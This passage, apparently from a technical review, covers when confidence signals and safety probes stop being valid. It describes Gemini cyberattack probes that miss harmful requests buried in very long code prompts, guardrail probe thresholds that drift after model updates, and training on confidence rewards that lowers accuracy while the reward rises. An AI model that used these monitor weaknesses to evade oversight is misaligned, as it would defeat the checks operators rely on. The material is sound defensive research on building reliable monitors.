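If this is right, raising the guidance scale should strengthen a weak reaction but not correct a misdirected one. It also shouldn't make an event happen late in the video, because the scale is the same for every frame. On Mochi, the results fit all three predictions. A higher scale cut the failure rate on rare combinations from 47% to 30%. For negations, it repaired 17% of failures, while just rerunning the model repaired 25% and a published method that steers away from the unwanted content repaired 50%. It made no significant difference to timed events.

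The explanation is only partial. If a higher scale pushed the picture further towards vehicles, it should also make failures on negations more common, but it did not at any of three higher settings. Kang and Zwicker therefore claim only that raising the scale doesn't correct the misdirected reaction.

Their results on CogVideoX also show that little of the practical advice carries over. A higher guidance scale raised that model's failure rate on rare combinations from 52% to 72% and cut it on negations from 39% to 26%. Both effects were the opposite of those on Mochi, although demand had the same signs on both models. Some of the new failures were blank or meaningless videos, which suggests that CogVideoX tolerates less guidance, but the harm remained when they excluded those videos. They conclude that users should measure the effect of the scale again on each model. The same applies to the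 demand threshold of 0.59 that they found for rare combinations on Mochi. A higher scale repaired 65% of failures above it and 39% below it, but the threshold's confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 1.14.

Pooling hid much of the signal here as well. The researchers added demand to a formula that predicts failure from the wording of the prompt. When they assumed one relationship for all prompts, the AUROC rose by 0.001 on CogVideoX and 0.056 on HunyuanVideo. When they instead let the relationship differ between the three kinds of prompt and added a measure of the reaction's direction, it rose by 0.011 and 0.104. Some of the difference may come from the added measure, but a single relationship averages positive correlations with negative ones, so it understates both.

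Pooling inputs from different categories can also make a signal look better than it is. The wording of a negation prompt predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.82. But the negations fell into eight categories with very different failure rates, including one in which no model ever failed, and the wording revealed the category. Wording may be of little use within a category. An operator should therefore look for signals that separate good from bad outputs within each category as well as across them.

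Demand is a weak signal even when used correctly. Within one kind of prompt, it predicted failure with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.72. In a smaller sample of 64 negation prompts, the positive relationship disappeared. Chance also limits how well any such score could predict failure, because only about 60% of timed prompts gave the same result across three attempts on Mochi. The evidence for a reversal is that the signs agree across three models, not the size of any one correlation. Kang and Zwicker recommend using demand to choose a remedy after a video has failed, and advise against using it to predict failures.

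### Probes for Gemini on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack probes for Gemini show how a change in one obvious feature, length, can defeat a signal that otherwise works. The researchers trained the probes mostly on short prompts and deliberately used different kinds of data to set thresholds and test. For ordinary requests, they used traffic from one Google product for training and from another for the later stages. They set thresholds on non-coding requests and tested only on coding requests.

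Neither the training data nor the data for setting thresholds contained long prompts. The researchers made long test prompts by attaching whole collections of code to short requests. The ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last collection.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short requests flagged | Ordinary long requests flagged |
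|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

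The linear probe fails because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request of 200 tokens scores +5 per token, and the 900,000 tokens of code around it score −1 each. The average is almost identical to the −1 that code alone would score. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but its score is still a weighted average, so a large number of ordinary tokens can outweigh a few important ones.

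MultiMax, one of the new designs, scores each token with several "heads", takes each head's highest score in the prompt, and adds these together. Other tokens can't dilute a harmful request's score, but a long prompt contains more tokens that might score high by chance. If one ordinary token in a million exceeds the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Although the error rates alone can't confirm it, this may be a case of a moved threshold, in which long attacks still score higher than long ordinary prompts but both exceed a threshold set on short ones.

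The rolling-means probe is a compromise. With vⱼ as the score of token j and αⱼ as the weight that the probe gives it, each head computes

maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ ÷ Σ αⱼ),

where both sums run over the ten tokens ending at position t. One stray token is less likely to raise an average over ten, while a harmful request is long enough to fill the whole window. The AlphaEvolve probe came from an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's program and kept the versions that did best. Both new probes learned only from short contexts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

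Someone who hadn't held out long prompts could easily have picked the wrong design. The attention probe was among the best on public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source. Even on the Gemini tests, its weighted average error was only 3.5%, slightly lower than the 3.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model. The missed long attacks did raise that average, since the same kind of probe had an average error of 2.4% when trained on long prompts. But nobody could tell from 3.5% alone that the probe missed 88% of long attacks, which is the practical reason for reporting the error on the worst category.

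Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-means probe for further work after seeing the test results, so its 3.0% figure on long attacks may be slightly optimistic. The probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, a category with only 41 attacks in the training data.

When the researchers' two-threshold gate passed about 8% of inputs from this probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error was lower than the probe's or Flash's alone, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers reason that language models perform better on unfamiliar inputs because they are more general, but Flash-Lite still missed 55% of long attacks. The gate also won't pass a long attack to the language model if the probe scores it as low as ordinary code, so the operator should test the whole arrangement, not just its parts, on held-out categories.

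### A probe that kept its advantage

Some signals carry over to new inputs. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by irrelevant text and a question about one of the pairs. A probe read the answer from the model's activations, and the researchers treated a mismatch between the probe's answer and the model's as a sign of error. Across 16 models, this signal's AUROC averaged 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence.

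In another test, on six models, they trained the probe once, froze it and changed the inputs. The table shows how far its AUROC exceeded that of confidence:

| Change to the inputs | Average advantage | Lowest of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.120 | +0.018 |
| New words in the pairs | +0.110 | +0.039 |
| New style of irrelevant text | +0.104 | +0.032 |
| Different amount of irrelevant text | +0.086 | +0.040 |
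| New words and new style | +0.074 | −0.081 |
| Different amount and new style | +0.073 | −0.149 |

The probe kept its advantage over confidence on every model when either the amount of text or the style changed, but when both changed, it did worse than confidence on one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, where its advantage had been smallest to begin with. Its advantage on that model was 0.085 with a different amount of text, 0.032 with a new style, and −0.149 with both.

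The probe may have carried over so well because its reading depended on the question being asked. When the researchers kept the list of pairs fixed and changed only which noun they asked about, the probe's reading followed the question on 15 of the 16 models more often than it would have if it depended only on which words were present or which came last. They didn't test whether this explains the transfer. The result also measures only the probe's advantage over confidence, which would stay the same if both signals weakened equally. The task is artificial, with single-token answers.

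The probe did worse when the task changed. When a later instruction replaced one of the actions in the list, the probe's accuracy on questions the model got wrong was close to that of guessing among the listed actions. The new vocabulary and filler text had not changed the task. For the clinic, moving from questions about one disease to questions about another might be a milder change of that kind, but moving from factual questions to summaries of test reports changes the task and needs its own test.

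Combinations of features are the hardest to cover. If each of the clinic's five features has three possible values, there are 243 combinations, and most will have too few labelled answers to test. The clinic can start with the combinations that will be most common, then add those that pair two categories where the gate was already weak, such as long reports in Portuguese. For untested combinations, a nurse can check the answers instead of having the gate release them automatically, until there are enough labels to measure the error rate.

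## What happens when outputs are selected or trained by the signal

Even on familiar inputs, a signal can become unreliable once a system uses it to select outputs or train the model. When the clinic's physicians measured the gate's error rates, they labelled one answer per question, whatever its entropy. If the assistant keeps generating answers until one has low entropy, patients see a different mix of answers from the one the physicians labelled. The difference grows if engineers train the model to write low-entropy answers.

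### Retrying until an answer passes

The clinic's gate flags 22.4% of answers, and an engineer may suggest letting the assistant try again whenever an answer is flagged. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) describes a published method that samples responses one at a time until one meets a confidence threshold.

Suppose the assistant gets the same 10% of questions wrong on every try and the rest right. Suppose also that entropy varies independently between tries, so each wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing and each right answer has an 84% chance. With up to k tries per question, the gate releases 1,000 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ) wrong answers a day and 9,000 × (1 − 0.16ᵏ) right ones. The last column uses the earlier costs of $50 for withholding a right answer and $200 for releasing a wrong one.

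| Tries allowed | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Selective risk | Daily cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 77.6% | 2.6% | $112,000 |
| 2 | 360 | 91.3% | 3.9% | $83,500 |
| 3 | 488 | 94.5% | 5.2% | $99,400 |
| 10 | 893 | 98.9% | 9.0% | $178,500 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | $200,000 |

With unlimited tries, the gate only delays answers, and patients see as many errors as they would without it. Most of the harm comes from the later tries. By the third try, the assistant gets 640 of the remaining questions wrong and only 230 right, so 40% of the answers released on that try are wrong. A second try is still worth allowing at these costs, but if a wrong answer cost $1,000, the clinic should allow only one try.

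*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found a similar pattern in computer programs. The researchers had models write programs until one passed a set of simple tests, then used more thorough tests to find which passing programs were wrong. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong one lost between zero and eight. Even when computing was treated as free, the best number of tries was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number of tries for a weak model could be zero.

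These results depend on errors repeating. If every try had a fresh 10% chance of being wrong, the clinic's selective risk would stay at 2.6% however many tries it allowed. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for this case. If a is the chance that a try is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all, then the chance of ending with a right answer after N tries is

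(a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

More tries raise the second factor, the chance that anything passes, but don't change a ÷ s. For the clinic, a ÷ s is 0.756 ÷ 0.776, or 97.4%.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. One Llama model solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten tries would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar found that the rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Different checks also make some of the same mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

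Adding judges doesn't always help. Iyengar compared a single judge's verdict with the majority verdict of nine. On the mathematics problems, using nine verdicts raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy with 64 candidates per question rose by 4.8 percentage points.

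Retries are riskiest on hard questions. Suppose a model gets a question right 2% of the time, and a check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Then 29% of the accepted answers will be right. Bae studied how to divide a fixed number of tries among many questions. With a reliable check, focusing the tries on questions that a related model had solved raised the share of the hardest set solved from 14% to 27%. That gain almost vanished when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers, and the clinic's gate accepts 20% of them.

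The clinic can find out where it stands by running the real retry loop on labelled questions and counting errors separately for each try.

### Choosing the highest score among many candidates

A system can also write many answers and keep the one with the best signal. Suppose signal and quality both follow bell curves, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If their correlation is ρ, an answer with signal s has an expected quality of ρs. The highest signal among 1,000 answers is expected to be 3.24, so with a correlation of 0.5, that answer's expected quality is 1.62.

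This is a large improvement over a random candidate, but only half of what someone taking the signal at face value would expect. Part of the winner's high score is luck, because choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality.

The bell curve matters here because it makes extreme values very rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 200 has a fault that produces an extreme signal, such as repeating one sentence over and over, which makes every token easy to predict. Give these candidates a signal of 6 and average quality:

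| Candidates | Expected quality of the winner, bell curves only | Expected quality, one in 200 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.01 |

Among 1,000 candidates there is almost always a faulty one, and it scores highest on the signal. But the faults lower the overall correlation between the signal and quality only from 0.50 to 0.46, so a test on ordinary outputs would hardly reveal them.

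More generally, the result depends on whether the signal's errors or the outputs' quality has heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme values. If the errors have heavier tails, the highest scores come mostly from error, and the expected quality of the top-scoring output can fall back to average as the number of candidates grows. If quality has heavier tails, the highest scores come mostly from quality, and selection works better than it does with the bell curves.

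For answers that are either right or wrong, Iyengar proves that the selected answer's chance of being right approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the score range. AUROC is a poor guide to that share. One score that combined the ratings of many models chose right answers 86% to 93% of the time on the mathematics problems but about 43% of the time on GPQA, which was worse than asking a single judge once.

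These are examples of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms:

- *regressional*: selecting high scores also selects lucky errors, as in the gap between 3.24 and 1.62
- *extremal*: the relationship at extreme scores differs from the one people measured, as with the repeated sentences
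- *causal*: raising the signal doesn't raise quality, because the signal was never a cause of quality
- *adversarial*: someone who knows about the signal manipulates it, like a spy who practises for the polygraph

### Gains from choosing answers by confidence

Selection by confidence has nevertheless worked well on mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues used their finding about unstable entropy to design a score that counts sudden rises in entropy and gives them more weight when entropy varies a lot overall. They had models write up to 128 answers to each problem and kept the eight with the steadiest entropy. The average accuracy of the kept answers, compared with no selection, rose from 29.9% to 54.5% for a small Qwen mathematics model, from 40.9% to 61.9% for a larger model of the same family, and from 58.8% to only 62.2% for a general model.

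Accuracy also depended on the choice of signal. In a vote among 16 answers from the small model, weighting each answer by its steadiness gave 60.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for average entropy.

Steadiness was much better for discarding bad answers than for ranking good ones. With eight answers to choose from, the steadiest was right 46.3% of the time, compared with an average of 29.9%. With 128, the steadiest was right 54.1% of the time, no better than the average of the eight steadiest. An operator with a signal like this should use it to remove the worst candidates, then choose among the rest by another method, such as a vote.

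Even that can fail, since filtering by confidence before a vote lowered accuracy on one of the competitions that Fu and colleagues tested.

### Training a model to be confident

Training on a signal changes the model, whereas using the signal only to select outputs does not. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The program usually compares answers with a key, so someone has to know the right answers. Several groups have tried to avoid needing a key by using the model's own confidence as the reward.

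One such reward is *self-certainty*. With |V| as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, its value at one position is

c = −(1/|V|) Σ log(|V| × p(v)),

which is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the probabilities become more uneven. The reward is the average of c over the answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained small models on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty or low entropy as the reward. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps and then fell. For one Qwen model, they counted right answers on a test of 500 problems:

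| Training steps | Right answers in the required format | Right answers in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The early gain came entirely from format, because the model learned to put answers where the marking program looked for them. (The paper prints 235 as the last total, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 right answers and 235 wrong ones, so it has probably swapped the two.)

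Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little, perhaps because they had less to learn about format. A model with extensive mathematical training kept improving throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward suppresses words such as "but" and "wait", at which models tend to be uncertain and often reconsider. A model that knows the subject well may not need these words.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why the gains run out. Suppose the reward is 1 for answers that match the model's most common answer and 0 for the others, and let p be the current probability of the common answer. Training also penalises moving away from the current model, with strength β. The best response to this reward changes p to

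p′ = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each step multiplies the odds of the common answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 60% goes to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right, so training strengthens whichever answer the model already gave most often. He et al. extend the argument to rewards based on entropy and self-certainty.

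In one test, a model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with low entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

On about 17,000 problems, rewarding agreement initially worked as well as training with an answer key, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Adjusting the training settings changed when accuracy fell, but even the most stable settings led to collapse at about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made outputs collapse into very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy made them collapse into repetition, much like the invented faulty candidates above.

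Training on 32 or 128 problems avoided collapse for all 600 steps of the experiment, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. In one run, the model's most common answer was wrong for nearly all of the 32 training problems, yet its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems rose. He et al. think training on so few problems changes the model too little to damage its general reasoning. They consider the method suitable for adapting a model to a small set of problems, but not for long training.

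In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters using self-certainty as the only reward. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while its accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. In one answer from late in training, a model computed 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but left 142 out of its list of the divisors of 284, even though it checked the list repeatedly. Its self-certainty was higher than at the model's best stage.

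Stopping in time gives better results. The table shows average accuracy on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions:

| Model | Before training | Self-certainty reward, best stage | Comparison method, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% |

However, Lu and colleagues needed labelled answers to find the best stage, so the middle column doesn't show what confidence can achieve without labels. The last column comes from their method, which needed no labels for choosing when to stop. It sorts the tokens of each answer by certainty and compares answers at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. To beat another answer, an answer must win on at least eight levels, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. This makes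 it harder for an answer to earn a reward through a few very certain tokens. The method lost little accuracy by the end of these runs, but the models were small and the experiments don't rule out a later collapse.

### Rewards that include a check on correctness

A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, concludes that rewards are easier to exploit when they depend less on independent evidence. One remedy is to keep checking answers against an answer key and use confidence only as a supplement. *ERR+* (2026) rewards drops in entropy during reasoning, which are a sign of growing confidence, but only when the final answer is right.

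*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence q in each answer and combines a reward for correctness with a penalty for misplaced confidence. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, such a reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p². Answers that are more likely to be right therefore still earn a higher expected reward than deliberately wrong answers given with zero confidence, which score 0.

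Rewarding certainty alone can make models overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that adding a term that pushes entropy down increased overconfidence, while a term that kept entropy up reduced it.

Training the clinic's model to produce low entropy would make the gate look better even if accuracy fell, because fewer answers would exceed the threshold and coverage would rise. If the clinic wants to use entropy for its gate, it should keep entropy out of the reward. Even ordinary training can change what entropy indicates, but a reward for low entropy directly trains the model to lower the number the gate uses.

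### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Doctors once made the same mistake with heart patients when they assumed that drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats would save lives. After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The mechanism seemed clear, because an extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) recounts that regulators licensed such drugs because they suppressed arrhythmia.

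The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the United States in 1987, tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevented deaths. It recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who averaged at least six extra beats an hour. Every patient first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial. Researchers then randomly assigned them to either the drug that had reduced their extra beats or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

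The organisers stopped the tests of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. The main report, published in 1991, gave these results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

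Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. The trial admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so a failure to suppress them can't explain the higher death rate. It probably arose because the drugs slow electrical conduction through the heart, which can itself cause fatal rhythms in damaged tissue. Counting extra beats was a reasonable way to judge an untreated patient's risk, but a low count was falsely reassuring once the drugs had produced it, which is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

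### The Prentice criteria and their critics

Trials often measure a *surrogate*, such as extra beats, in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as death. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for when this is valid. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give the conditions that Prentice derived from this. With λ(t) as the rate of the outcome at time t, S as the surrogate and Z as the treatment, the main two are

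λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t).

Prentice required that, once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must change the average risk of the outcome.

An operator can test a gate the same way, with retrying as the treatment, passing the gate as the surrogate and a wrong answer as the outcome. The first condition then requires passing answers to have the same error rate whichever try produced them. In the retry example, 2.6% of the answers that pass on the first try are wrong, compared with 40% of those that pass on the third, so the condition fails. For training, the operator can check whether answers with the same entropy are as likely to be wrong afterward as they were before.

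MacCormick and colleagues list several objections to the criteria. The first condition is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's entire effect, which few real surrogates could do. Researchers test this condition by looking for a remaining difference, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none, so the test can reject a surrogate but never confirm one. The criteria also don't account for other factors that may affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

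They also do not rule out the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. Suppose patients recover if their blood score is at least 5, and ten patients all score 5. A treatment raises one patient's score to 20 and lowers the other nine to 4. The average score rises from 5 to 5.6, but one patient recovers instead of ten. Recovery depends only on the score, so the first condition holds perfectly.

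Later methods compare many trials to see how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. For a signal, the equivalent would be to record the change in signal and the change in accuracy for each of a series of training runs or selection rules. This is more useful than a single correlation across answers, but MacCormick and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out the paradox either.

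They also describe three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, which rely on background knowledge instead of a formula. Applied to training on low entropy, they are:

- Could the training harm accuracy in some way other than through entropy? It could, for example by discouraging the model from reconsidering.
- Could something else explain why low entropy goes with right answers? Easy questions may produce both.
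- Could the training lower entropy on different questions from those where low entropy indicates a right answer? It could, if entropy falls most on hard questions that the model gets wrong.

Answering "probably not" to all three questions would give some confidence that improving the signal improves quality. An operator who can't answer them, which is likely when the signal is unexplained, should label new outputs after any selection or training that uses the signal.

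## Keeping the gate valid when the model changes

The clinic's statement of use names one version of the assistant, and the clinic measured all its figures on that version. When the developer replaces it, the new version will give different probabilities to the same tokens, so entropy may rise or fall even if the answers are no better or worse. Its internal activations will also differ, but a probe's weights will still be fitted to the old ones. The gate won't show an error message, because it will still receive a number and compare it with the threshold.

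### Entropy in different models

Sharma and Chopra (*Think Just Enough*, 2025) used average token entropy to decide when a model could stop reasoning early. They tested two GPT-OSS models and one Qwen3 model on three sets of mathematics and science questions. Right answers had lower average entropy than wrong ones in all nine combinations of model and question set, by 0.66 to 1.95 standard deviations.

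Sharma and Chopra then tried Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA science questions. Right answers had an average entropy of 0.242 and wrong ones 0.255, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.230). If the scores follow bell curves, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the other three models on the same questions. Sharma and Chopra think entropy became informative in those models through reinforcement learning, which they say Llama 3.3 70B lacked. But they compared models from different developers, so the cause could be something else.

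Even where entropy works, the right threshold differs between models. Sharma and Chopra set the threshold at the average entropy of right answers, which on GPQA Diamond was 0.864 for the smaller GPT-OSS model and 0.576 for the larger one. If an operator upgraded from the smaller model to the larger and kept the old threshold, about 83% of the larger model's wrong answers would pass, compared with 14% at its own threshold. These estimates again assume that entropy follows a bell curve.

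Other studies also report thresholds that vary between models. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), the threshold that kept false alarms at 2% differed more than threefold across six models. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026), which uses entropy to decide when a model should reason at length, lists cut-offs from 10 to 39 for different models and warns that they may not suit a new one.

### How training can make wrong answers more confident

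Model updates often include more reinforcement learning. *Momentum for Reasoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies training on mathematics problems in which the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. It tracks entropy at "critical tokens", the 5% to 10% of tokens in an answer where the model is unusually uncertain and training has greatly changed the probability of the chosen token.

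Average entropy at these critical tokens started at about 1.6 for both right and wrong answers. It then fell faster in wrong answers and settled below the level for right ones. A gate that flagged high entropy at these tokens would eventually have flagged right answers more often than wrong ones.

The critical tokens are a small and specially chosen part of an answer, so this doesn't show that average entropy over the whole answer reverses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found a milder effect with average log-probability. Before training, a Qwen mathematics model gave its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap.

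A threshold can stop working even if the signal doesn't reverse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the same kind of reward, and its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A gate that released only answers with confidence above 0.95 would probably have withheld most answers before training and released most afterwards. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.312 before training and by 0.362 afterwards.

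The likely reason is that this reward does not discourage overconfidence, since it penalizes a confident wrong answer no more than any other wrong answer. A model would earn as much by spreading its probability over several right answers as by putting it all on one, so Ma and colleagues overstate the case when they offer a proof that putting it all on one is the best response to the reward.

### Probes and thresholds left unchanged through 16 updates

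Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how model updates affect a gate that uses a probe. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 tests over 16 updates of models with at most 9 billion parameters. Each test used five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for measuring the result.

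They counted a gate as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. It doubled in ten tests and halved in one. The table shows five of the updates:

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Detection rate, old | Detection rate, new | AUROC, old | AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
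| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last step of training | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, a factor of 15. (The table's 17.4 is the average of the ratios from the separate divisions.) Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests.

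This is the moved threshold described earlier. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1.01% of them lies 2.3 standard deviations above their average. If every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15%.

If the clinic's gate had these false-positive rates, it would wrongly block about 91 of the 9,000 correct answers each day before the update and 1,361 after it. The clinic would find out because patients would probably complain. The update to Mistral-7B-Instruct would be harder to notice, because the gate would flag less while missing far more of what it was meant to catch.

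Eight of the nine tests in Shire and Kim's first group showed damage, compared with three of nine in the second. The updates in the first group mostly turned base models into instruction-tuned ones, and both versions received the prompts as plain text. In the second group, nearly all the models were already instruction-tuned and received prompts in their usual chat format. Shire and Kim therefore can't say whether the kind of update or the prompt format caused the difference. They also set a selection rule in advance only for the second group, so eight out of nine is a poor estimate of how often updates cause damage.

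Small updates can also shift the gate's false-positive rate. When the researchers fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves, training on safety data moved the rate more than five times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as training on general instructions did. The shortest training runs, of 25 steps, caused the largest shifts.

### Checking and resetting the threshold with stored prompts

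A harmless prompt is still harmless when a new model reads it, so an operator can reuse old examples without labelling them again. Shire and Kim's check needs only the stored harmless prompts and the new model. Let T be the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ the average and standard deviation of the prompts' scores under the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same under the new one. With Q(z) as the chance that a value from a bell curve lies more than z standard deviations above the average, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

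G = Q((T − μ₁) ÷ σ₁) ÷ Q((T − μ₀) ÷ σ₀).

Suppose the threshold is −0.5, and an update moves the average from −4 to −3 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2. The estimated false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 10.6%, so G is about 11. The check raises an alarm when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of update and model layer from the first group. It flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases and cleared 89.8% of the undamaged ones. A rule based on a fall in AUROC of 0.05, or an AUROC below 0.70, caught 1.9% of the damaged cases. These percentages are less certain than they would be with 156 independent cases, because all the cases come from seven updates.

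Counting how many stored prompts exceed the threshold worked about as well as the formula, flagging 93.6% of damaged cases and clearing 88.6% of undamaged ones. A statistical test for any change in the scores flagged more of the damaged cases (96.6%) but cleared only 54.3% of the undamaged ones.

If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can set a new threshold on the same prompts. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first group. But it doesn't restore the detection rate. For the Mistral update in the table's first row, the detection rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the threshold was reset. The operator therefore also needs stored harmful prompts to see what the new threshold misses.

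### When the probe itself needs repair

A new threshold is not enough if the update has made the probe worse at ranking. Shire and Kim found almost no such decline, but Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found a large one. Duan trained probes for four properties on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and kept the probes fixed while the models went through 12 kinds of update. The study has 2,520 results, one for each combination of model, property, update, layer and training run.

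Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Large drops were most common in probes for private information (57%) and least common in probes for refusals (8%).

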